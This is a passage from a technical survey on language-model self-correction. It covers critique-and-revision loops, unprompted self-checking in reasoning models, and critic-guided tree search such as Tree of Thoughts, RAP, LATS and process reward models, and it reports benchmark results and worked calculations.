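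They also do not affect some of Reflexion's results, because the evaluators for those results did not use the true answer. On ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On HumanEval, it was a set of tests that the model had written itself.

### Where the loop breaks down

A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature to find out why papers disagreed. It sorted studies by whether the feedback came from the model itself, an outside tool or source of knowledge, or a model trained to correct. It also checked whether the first draft had been as good as the generator could make it. For example, if only the critic can use a search engine, an improvement may come from the search rather than the criticism,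 so a fair test would let the generator search before drafting.

One survey found no major study that fairly showed a model improving its own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. The apparent successes relied on an oracle or started from a weak first draft. Results were better when the feedback was reliable, such as the output of running a program, and when developers had trained models on large datasets to correct answers.

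Kamoi and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to the critique. Models can usually revise an answer when given reliable feedback, but they struggle to produce such feedback on their own reasoning. In Self-Refine, the critique was likewise at fault in 94% of the failed cases, but most of the bad critiques proposed an unsuitable fix, so finding the error is only part of the difficulty.

The survey makes an exception for tasks that a critic can split into easy checks. A model asked to name politicians born in New York may list several who were born elsewhere. A critic can check the list by asking where each person was born, and answering each question is easier than producing the whole list.

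### Tasks without a single right answer

The case for Self-Refine rests mainly on tasks where an answer can be better or worse without being wrong. For example, a critic can improve a dull reply about table tennis by noticing that it contains nothing about the game, without having to find a hidden error. Huang and colleagues accept that revision may work for style and safety, because a model can judge whether a reply is inappropriate more reliably than it can find a flaw in its own reasoning.

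They object that the critique prompt often contains information missing from the first prompt. In the task with up to 30 required concepts, the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear, but the critique prompt asked which ones were missing. In their own run, GPT-3.5 included 53.0% of the concepts in its first draft and 61.1% after revision, which took seven calls. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, a single call reached 81.8%. Applying the original critique and revision prompts to these better drafts lowered the figure to 75.1%.

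People often don't know all their criteria until they see a draft, and a critique prompt is a convenient place for a checklist. But these points don't apply to the result on required concepts, because the criterion there was known from the start and fits in one sentence.

Self-Refine's other experiments are harder to dismiss, because the objection was tested on only one of its tasks. Human judges preferred ChatGPT's revised output even to a set of four first drafts, so writing more drafts wouldn't explain the improvement. But those four drafts came from the original first prompt, so better instructions could still explain it. The content of the critique also mattered. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 when it revised without any. For graded tasks, the evidence favours revision, provided the first prompt already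 states every requirement the critic will apply.

### Why the results differ between models

The balance equation also explains part of the dispute over reasoning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured its two rates for 11 models. In their terms, a model's confidence is the share of its correct answers that it keeps (1 − b), and its critique score is the share of its wrong answers that it repairs (f). The table gives five of their results on GSM8K, with the limit calculated from the rates.

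| Model | Before | After one round | Spoiled (b) | Repaired (f) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy because it started above its limit, while Llama 3 8B started well below its own. This happened even though GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones than Llama did. A strong model can avoid a loss if it almost never abandons a correct answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did, but then revision has little effect.

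GPT-3.5 gained 2.7 points in Yang and colleagues' experiment but lost accuracy on the same benchmark when Huang and colleagues tested it. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too. Yang and colleagues showed the model its first answer and asked the question again, without suggesting that the answer contained a mistake.

A further test on Llama 3 8B varied the wording of the prompt. A prompt that pushed the model to look for errors raised its repair rate only from 44.9% to 47.9%, but raised the share of correct answers it spoiled from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the formula, the limit falls from 84% to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy of 71%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates. Changing the wording mostly trades one kind of mistake for the other, and reducing both at once generally takes training.

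*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, by Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on a common set of tasks. The table shows accuracy averaged over several models. "Chain of thought" means a single call with a prompt to reason step by step.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 86.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 18.6% |
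| Chain of thought | 92.0% | 72.6% | 78.0% | 16.5% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 19.3% |
| Reflexion with tools | 89.9% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 26.9% |

These figures favour revision more than the earlier studies did, but revision may not explain all the gains. On GSM8K, Self-Refine did no better than one call with step-by-step reasoning, so the extra reasoning may account for the whole gain. The largest gain, on GPQA, starts from a baseline below the 25% that guessing would give on a four-option test. Something other than scientific ability probably lowered that baseline, such as answers in the wrong format, which a second call could fix without any real criticism. The improvement on MATH is better evidence for revision, since step-by-step prompting didn't produce it. However, each dataset had only about 100 questions, so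 small differences mean little.

Reflexion depended heavily on outside help here too. Without tools, it lowered accuracy on three of these four tests by 10 to 19 points. Tie and colleagues also report that reasoning models gained little from added correction, which made them take much longer, though the results varied by model. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed near its baseline on most tests, while QwQ-32B improved on most.

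### Revising or starting again

Even when revision raises accuracy, discarding rejected drafts and writing fresh ones might raise it more for the same amount of computing. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and the critic from the earlier example rejects 24 wrong drafts and six correct ones out of 100. If the generator repairs a third of the rejected wrong drafts and spoils half of the rejected correct ones, 11 of the 30 revised drafts are correct, and total accuracy rises to 65%. If it writes 30 fresh drafts instead, and 60% of these are correct, that gives 18 correct drafts and a total accuracy of 72%. Writing fresh drafts also requires only a label from the critic, not a written critique.

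In practice, the critic rejects more drafts on hard questions, where a fresh attempt is less likely to succeed. With these numbers, revising beats starting again only where a fresh draft would be right less than 37% of the time. Revision therefore makes most sense on problems that the generator rarely solves from scratch but can solve once someone points out the mistake.

Majority voting is another alternative. Huang and colleagues compared it with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers to GSM8K problems and then revised their own. One round of debate, which took six answers in all, reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for a vote over six independent answers. After a second round, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a vote over nine. Debate improved on a single answer, but voting was more accurate for the same number of answers.

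More recent models show a similar disadvantage when they write their attempts one after another. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared sequential and independent attempts at mathematics and code, using Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and found that independent attempts did better. The study tested three explanations: sequential attempts lack a final step to combine the answers, the growing text hurts performance, and later attempts explore fewer different solutions. Reduced exploration had the largest effect. The models also showed activity in induction heads, parts of the network that copy patterns from earlier in the text, which would make it easy to repeat a previous solution. A generator revising its answer also has the old solution in its context, although revision guided by a good critique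 differs from simply making another attempt.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method that combines revision with voting. It writes N independent drafts, takes each through D rounds of further reasoning, self-critique and correction, and returns the most common final answer, so no critic has to choose the winner. This could produce correct answers to questions that an ordinary vote gets wrong. For example, if a generator answers a question correctly 30% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake, a large vote over fresh drafts will select the mistake. If each round of revision repairs 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of correct ones, the share of correct drafts rises to 42.5% after one round and 51.9% after two, and a large enough vote then selects the correct answer. If revision spoils more answers than it repairs, it can change the result of a vote from a correct answer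 to a wrong one.

The method needs many model calls, because each round adds three per draft. Eight drafts and two rounds take 56 calls, so the fair comparison is with a vote over about 56 fresh drafts, or however many can be generated with the same number of tokens.

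## Self-checking inside a single chain of reasoning

The revision loops described so far need a program that calls a critic and then a generator. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, often check their work without such a program. Partway through a chain, the model writes something like "wait, let me check", recomputes a result, and either continues or changes its approach.

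### How models acquire the habit

In the usual training method, the model writes several chains for a problem with a known answer, and a program compares each final answer with the true one. Training then makes the text of the successful chains more likely. Suppose one chain for the razor problem reaches 75 cents, continues "wait, the second pack is free" and ends with 25 cents. It gets the full reward, so training reinforces the correction, though nobody told the model to check. But a chain that was right all along gets the same reward even if it includes a needless check, so training does little to discourage checks that find nothing.

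*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as scaling up the self-checking that models already do occasionally. Models can also learn the habit from examples. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" at the start of sentences in public fine-tuning datasets. In ordinary instruction datasets, only 5% to 10% of responses contained any. In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the median response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

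More training doesn't always make models reconsider their reasoning more often, at least when the models are small. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and examined over a million chains. The models switched strategy in about 6.3% of them, and the rate didn't rise as training went on. However, the training was short, and the study counted only changes of strategy, which are rarer than simple rechecks of a sum.

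Unlike a separate critique, an unprompted check happens in the same call as the original reasoning, so the model rereads a result with all the reasoning that produced it still in context. The check also usually produces no separate verdict. A program receives only the finished chain, so it can't average the scores of several checks or set a threshold for acceptance.

### The same mistake in two places

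Tsui tested whether models correct a mistake more readily in someone else's text than in their own. He inserted a wrong answer or faulty reasoning into the model's unfinished output and let the model continue, then put the same mistake in the user's message instead. Neither version asked the model to check anything. The simplest questions were like "What is 1 + 1?", with the answer 3 already given. The table shows how often 14 models, none in a reasoning mode, went on to give the right answer.

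| Where the mistake was | Simple questions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own output | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own output, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own output, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

He defined the *blind spot* as the share of this ability that disappears when the mistake is the model's own:

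blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in own output / correction rate in user's message)

For school mathematics, the blind spot calculated from the table is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The average over all models and datasets was 64.5%, and appending "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. With "Wait" appended, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it (91.8% compared with 90.8%). Tsui concluded that ordinary models can correct such mistakes but don't do so unprompted.

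A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that models tend to stop after a complete answer. Several models wrote nothing more, which counted as a failure to correct, whereas a mistake in the user's message forces the model to reply. The test also contained only mistakes, so it could not show whether "Wait" makes models abandon correct answers. The earlier experiments, in which prompts to look for errors led models to change correct answers to wrong ones, suggest that this risk is real.

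Words such as "wait" matter less in a model that already checks its own reasoning. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, set the probability of about 30 such words, including "wait" and "hmm", to zero in two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gained about two or three points on three of four benchmarks and lost 1.7 points on the fourth, GSM8K. It also kept checking its reasoning. In one GSM8K response, it wrote that it must have misunderstood the problem, then reread it and changed its answer. Counting these words is therefore an unreliable way to measure checking.

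Inserted errors can make models look better at correcting themselves than they are. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the chains of four reasoning models. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its chain in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH-500 problems. Three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 did so in under 6% of GSM8K problems. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, these models ended the chain with a wrong result and then gave the right final answer.

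A right answer after an inserted error doesn't prove that the model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes correction from silent bypass, in which the model reaches the right answer without addressing the faulty step. Phan and colleagues argue that their models did more than solve the problem again, because recoveries still occurred when the models were given only the faulty chain, without the question.

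Whatever the mechanism, the correction almost vanished when the mistakes were natural. When a model's own chain ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right in at most about one case in nine (calculated from the reported figures). This makes sense, because a model's own mistakes are steps that were probable under the model, whereas it would almost never write an artificial error such as 3 + 4 = 6.

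### After the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied natural mistakes in eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 chains from each model. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and compared the two answers.

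Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. But the 2% is a share of all reflections, most of which followed an answer that was already right. Suppose 100 chains each contain a first answer and four reflections, making 400 reflections in total, and 80 of the first answers are right. If the model corrects four of the 20 wrong first answers, only 1% of its reflections are corrections, but they fix 20% of its wrong first answers.

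Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers gives a fairer measure. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. The gain is net of any correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

| Model | First answer | Final answer | Net share of wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
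| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

These averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. Qwen3-8B repaired about two thirds of its wrong first answers on MATH-500, but only 2% on AIME 2024 and 9% on AIME 2025. It also reflected more on the easier set, averaging 6.9 candidate answers per chain compared with 3.7 on AIME 2025. The MATH-500 repair rate may be too high, because a chain would look like a mistake followed by a repair if the marking model mistook an intermediate value for an answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives some reason for caution, since checks after the answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers in its sample, and all five changes were to formatting.

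Training on chains with more reflection still made models more accurate. Kang and colleagues cut correct chains at the first candidate answer, the second and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version. Every version had the same total number of tokens, so those with longer chains covered fewer problems. With chains from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, corrections accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points. The researchers suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

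Training on examples of successful corrections didn't teach the models to correct themselves. When the share of training chains containing a successful correction rose from 0% to 100%, the chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed at around 4% to 6%. Reinforcement learning mainly improved first answers. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflections improved by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

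If reflections seldom change the answer, a system could save computation by stopping early. A small model that detected candidate answers ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one, which saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. This increased the number of wrong answers by about a quarter, so the discarded checks had helped accuracy. Adding a second small model, which predicted from each question whether to allow up to three candidates instead, reduced the loss to 2.9 points and the saving to 24.5%.

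### Checks before the first answer

This measure counts an answer as a first try even if the model corrected several mistakes before reaching it. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that chose the wrong sign partway through a physics problem, noticed the error, and reached the correct answer of 4.43 metres per second. Kang and colleagues' method would record this as a correct first answer with no correction.

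Long and colleagues measured these earlier checks by using GPT-5 to label each step in chains from four reasoning models. The labels separated rechecks of an existing result from rethinks, in which the model changes its approach. About a third of steps were reflective. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed the result. The other 5% to 15% corrected something, a higher share than among reflections after a first answer. The share seems to depend on the problems and on how researchers identify the checks, because about 30% were corrective in a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks that Long and colleagues built from older competition problems.

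They then tried to stop the model from rechecking. Whenever it began a recheck, a program inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three models, and the chains became 11% to 13% shorter. A more selective version looked up similar rechecks in the collection and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This version still shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 8.6%, and accuracy was 0.5 points higher than without any intervention, a difference small enough to be noise.

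The evidence supports the view that most self-checking confirms earlier results, but not that self-checking is useless. A model that gets 95% of its intermediate results right will mostly confirm them even if its checks are perfect. The evidence only partly supports the view that the useful checking happens earlier, since stopping the rechecks reduced Qwen3-8B's performance less than cutting off everything after its first answer. The experiment may underestimate the value of early checks, because the inserted sentence didn't always stop the rechecks and the experiment didn't try to stop rethinks.

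It is less clear what rethinks contribute. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theory in which reflection helps if the model can locate an early mistake, go back and continue from there. In a small test, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct could sometimes identify the exact step where the researchers had inserted an error, but they had asked it to look for one. In the chains that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied, spontaneous changes of strategy usually went with lower accuracy. That doesn't prove the changes do harm, since a model may change strategy mainly when it is already doing badly on a problem.

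d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration themselves, with a second call that added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". When they did this for answers on which the model was uncertain, measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. This fits the earlier balance between repairs and damage, because uncertain answers are probably wrong more often.

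These 2026 experiments on rechecks, blocked words, inserted errors and changes of strategy all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The strongest current systems may check themselves better, but outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on them. Tsui left out closed models because researchers have too little control over text inserted into the models' output.

### Tasks with rules but no single answer

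In mathematics, a model can check its work by recomputing it. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) instead used a task with many possible answers and strict rules. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, had to produce four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models could invent questions or adapt existing riddles, but they couldn't copy from published versions of the test.

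Only 59 of 256 questions were valid on the first attempt. Three language models acting as judges flagged the failures, and the model then explained what had gone wrong and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But when a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before in 85% of cases. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Simply asking for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice the models wrote for themselves, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having another try.

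This was a prompted loop with outside judges, so it doesn't directly measure unprompted checking. The reasoning models could check their questions against the rules before submitting them, but had no advantage. On the first attempt, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, both averaged one valid question in four. In one chain, o4-mini considered a well-known riddle about lily pads, recalled the rule against copying, and wrongly concluded that the riddle wasn't in the test. It submitted the riddle, then submitted it again with the same justification after the judges rejected it.

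## How a critic steers and prunes a search tree

A reasoning model can reject a step and try another, but it still writes a single chain, and the rejected text stays in its context. In tree search, an ordinary program keeps several unfinished answers at once, and a critic's scores determine which ones the generator extends.

In a search over text, a *state* is the question plus the steps written so far, and a *step* is the next piece of text. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) used one equation as a step in an arithmetic puzzle, one word in a crossword and a whole plan in a writing task. A step has to be short enough for the generator to produce several different ones but long enough for the critic to judge, so a single token is too short. Different next steps from the same state form *branches*. *Depth* is the number of steps after the question, and the *frontier* is the set of states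 the program could still extend. To return to an earlier state, the program only has to send the model the earlier text again.

### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. According to *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), any four numbers can form nearly 13,000 distinct expressions. A conventional program can try all of them almost instantly, so the game is useful only as a test of search with language models.

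Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two numbers into one, so an answer takes three steps. The program first prompts the model to propose possible next steps, which might include these four:

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, 4 × (9 − 3) |
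| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The critic has to estimate the last column. It is the same model, given a different prompt that asks for a rating of the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model tries a few quick combinations and considers whether the numbers are clearly too big or too small. The program samples three ratings for each candidate, converts them into a score and keeps the best five candidates.

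The model then proposes next steps for each of the five. From 4, 4 and 10, it might propose 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10, or 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. Only the second pair can make 24. The program ranks all the new candidates together, again keeps the best five, and repeats the process for the third step. One resulting solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

In May 2023, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, compared with 4.0% for a single step-by-step chain. This comparison favors the search, which generated about 5,500 tokens per game, nearly as many as 100 chains. When an oracle chose the best of 100 chains, GPT-4 solved 49%. The search still did much better, and without an oracle, but it cost more per game ($0.74 compared with $0.47). Around 60% of the single chains had already failed at the first step, for example by starting with 4 + 9, and a chain can't undo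 a step.

Good proposals mattered more than good ratings here. The search solved 64% of games with GPT-4 as the generator and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the critic, 31% with the roles reversed, and 19% with GPT-3.5 in both roles.

Most of the model calls are ratings. If the model proposed eight steps for every state, one game would take 11 proposal calls and 264 rating calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reaches a similar total from the reported results, with about 70 states visited and four calls for each.

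### Which branch to extend next

Keeping the best five states at each depth is only one way to search. The table compares methods on a tree where each state has eight possible next steps and an answer takes three steps. Each candidate counts as one critic call.

| Method | What the critic's score is for | When a branch is lost for good | Critic calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Choosing one next step | Another step from the same state scores higher | 24 |
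| Beam search, width 5 | Ranking all candidates at one depth | Five others at that depth score higher | 88 |
| Depth-first search with backtracking | Ordering the next steps and abandoning bad ones | Its score falls below a threshold, or the budget runs out | 24 to 584 |
| Best-first search | Ranking the whole frontier | The budget runs out before its turn | 24 to 584 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Updating a running value for each branch | The budget runs out before the program returns to it | Up to 24 per iteration |

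In every method, a step that the generator never proposes is also lost, however good the critic is.

For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues use a beam search that keeps up to five states at each depth, though they call it breadth-first search. Reducing the limit to one makes the search greedy, and GPT-4 then solved 45% of games instead of 74%. A beam can drop a good state that the critic scores highly if enough other states at that depth score higher. The risk grows with the length of the answer. If a beam keeps the only good branch 90% of the time at each depth, the branch survives three depths 73% of the time, but ten depths only 35%.

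Depth-first search follows one branch until it reaches an answer or the critic rejects it, then goes back to the nearest untried alternative. Yao and colleagues used it for crosswords with five words across and five down. After filling in each word, GPT-4 judged whether the remaining clues could still be answered, and the program abandoned the branch if GPT-4 judged any of them impossible. For example, no word meaning "to heap" fits T, M, blank, S, blank. The search solved four of 20 puzzles and got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% of the words for a single chain of thought. Without backtracking, the search got 20% of the words right.

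The critic also pruned some correct boards. For example, GPT-4 mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found correct solutions to three puzzles that it could not solve within 100 steps with pruning. But the search got fewer words right overall without pruning (41.5%), so pruning helped despite the critic's mistakes.

Best-first search compares every state on the frontier, whatever its depth, and extends the one with the best score. A branch that looks poor at first stays available, and the program returns to it if the others turn out worse. The difficulty is comparing states at different depths fairly. A*, a classic version, ranks states by

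f = g + h

where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. This works well for road maps, where straight-line distance provides a natural h. Reasoning in text has no such measure. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, list substitutes for these terms, including trained predictors and similarity to good solutions from the past.

### Monte Carlo tree search, RAP and LATS

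Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs. It learns the value of a branch from what happens when the generator follows the branch to the end. Each iteration has four phases:

1. Select: starting from the question, the program moves down the tree until it reaches a state it has not yet extended.
2. Expand: the generator proposes several next steps from that state.
3. Roll out: the generator continues one of them to a complete answer.
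4. Back up: the program scores the result and updates the value of every state along the path.

When selecting, the program takes the branch with the highest

V + w × √(ln N / n)

where V is the branch's value so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and w controls how much the program favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has had ten visits. One branch has a value of 0.6 after seven visits, and another has 0.5 after three. With w = 1, the totals are 1.17 and 1.38, so the program tries the second branch again. With w = 0.2, they are 0.71 and 0.68, and it stays with the first.

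If the program chooses the second branch and the next rollout scores 1, averaging raises the branch's value to (3 × 0.5 + 1) / 4, or 0.625. The program could instead back up the highest score found so far. Wei and colleagues recommend this for code and averaging for mathematics. If one of ten rollouts passes reliable tests, the branch contains a working program, and the nine failures don't matter. With a noisier critic, the one high score may be a mistake.

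This kind of search never deletes a branch, but it can stop visiting a good one. If the generator finishes correctly from a good state 30% of the time, the first rollout from that state fails 70% of the time. After such a failure, a search with only ten or twenty iterations may never try the state again.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied the method to language models as RAP. The model proposes and scores steps, and also predicts the state each step leads to. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, it reads an action such as "pick up the orange block" and describes the new arrangement. With 20 iterations, LLaMA-33B solved 42% of puzzles that needed six moves. A single chain by the same model solved none, and a single chain by the much stronger GPT-4 solved 40%.

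The language model supplied only part of the score in that experiment. Another part came from counting how many goal conditions the predicted arrangement met, which gave the search a clear measure of progress. On GSM8K's school maths problems, which offer no such measure, RAP with ten iterations solved 48.6%, barely more than the 46.8% for a vote over ten chains. Combining the answers from all the iterations raised this to 51.6%. Each iteration takes more model calls than a chain, so the comparison favours RAP.

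LATS, a method from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, uses real outcomes instead of predicted ones. An agent searches Wikipedia, clicks on a web page or runs a program, and the critic scores the new state after reading what came back. The score combines the model's own rating with how often it proposed the same action:

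V = λ × rating + (1 − λ) × agreement

As in Reflexion, the model writes notes on failed attempts, which the program adds to later prompts for both the generator and the critic.

With GPT-3.5, LATS solved 44% of Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 40% for RAP and 20% for Tree of Thoughts. On 100 HotpotQA questions, it answered 63% correctly. This fell to 58% without the written notes and to 37% without the model's ratings, so the ratings helped guide the search. But an oracle told the system whether each final answer was right, so these results show that ratings help when something else checks the final answer.

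In the programming experiments, the search used only tests that the model had written itself, not an oracle. GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of HumanEval tasks with LATS and 68.1% with Reflexion. GPT-4 solved 92.7% with LATS, less than two percentage points more than with Reflexion. Each state was a complete program, so the tree consisted of successive revisions rather than partial answers.

LATS uses many tokens, averaging about 173,000 for each HotpotQA question it solved. That was slightly fewer than RAP and about 18% fewer than Tree of Thoughts in the same test. LATS also requires actions that the program can undo. Undoing changes to a draft is easy, but an agent often can't undo sending an email or paying for something.

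The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because a critic may be larger than the generator. Wei and colleagues suggest an approximation based on each model's size P, in parameters, and the number of tokens T that it processes:

compute ≈ 2 × P(generator) × T(generator) + 2 × P(critic) × T(critic) + external checks

If a generator with 7 billion parameters processes 10,000 tokens and a critic with 70 billion processes 5,000, the critic uses five times as much compute as the generator, or 83% of the total. Wei and colleagues report that using 20% to 30% of compute for evaluation works well across studies.

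### Where the score comes from

The same search can use very different scores. A prompted rating, like the one in the Game of 24, needs no training and lets the model reason before it answers, but each rating takes a full model call.

Scoring by the probability of the word "Yes" takes less computation because the model doesn't have to write anything, but the program needs access to its token probabilities. This works for single steps as it does for whole answers. In RAP, Hao and colleagues used it with the question "Is this reasoning step correct?" They also scored each proposed step by how likely the model was to generate it. This second score was essential for planning in Blocksworld but not very helpful in mathematics.

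In some tasks it is hard to score a branch on its own, so the critic compares branches instead. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write short passages that ended each paragraph with a given sentence. The model wrote five plans and chose one by voting five times, then wrote five passages from that plan and chose among them the same way. In a blind comparison, people preferred the result in 41 of 100 cases and a passage written from a single plan in 21. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) applies comparison to the Game of 24 by having the model judge which of two partial solutions is more likely to reach 24. However, any comparison produces a winner even when every branch is hopeless, so the program can't use it to decide when to backtrack.

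Completing a branch and judging the result avoids the need to evaluate an unfinished answer. This works best when the final check is reliable, as with software tests. Each score requires a whole completion, though, and a single completion is a noisy measure of the branch.

Developers can also train a critic for this job. A process reward model reads the question, the earlier steps and the newest step, and returns a score. In the simplest form of training, each step i of an example solution has a label yᵢ, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Training adjusts the model's scores rᵢ to reduce

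loss = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

For a good step, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.2 adds 1.61.

Producing the labels takes the most work, and Liu and colleagues describe several ways to do it. People can mark every step by hand, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to MATH problems. A program can also cut a solution off after a given step, have a generator complete it many times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. If 4 of 16 do, the step gets a value of 0.25, or a label of 1 if the developer accepts any step with at least one correct completion.

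Testing all 16 steps of a solution this way would take 256 completions. OmegaPRM needs fewer because it uses binary search to find the first error. If some completions from step 8 still succeed, the error is probably later, so the program tests step 12 next. Four tests, or 64 completions, are enough to find one error among 16 steps. The search can miss an error that the generator later corrects, because completions will still succeed after it.

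Some methods need no step labels. ImplicitPRM trains a model only on whole solutions, then scores a step by comparing the step's probability under the trained and original models.

### Valid steps and promising paths

A person labeling a step by hand usually judges whether it is valid, meaning correct given what came before. Labels made from completions instead estimate the step's value, the chance that the generator will reach the right answer from there.

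In the Game of 24, 4 + 9 = 13 is a valid step with a value of zero. A critic that checked only the arithmetic would keep this branch, and the generator would waste calls on it. An invalid step can also have a high value if the generator usually corrects the mistake. In the earlier experiments with inserted errors, some models often reached the right answer despite a false sum in their reasoning.

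A position's value also depends on the generator that completes the solution. Suppose a strong generator reaches 24 from 6, 9 and 13 in 90% of attempts and a weak one in 30%. The position's value is then three times as high for the strong generator. A process reward model trained on one generator's completions may therefore misjudge branches for another.

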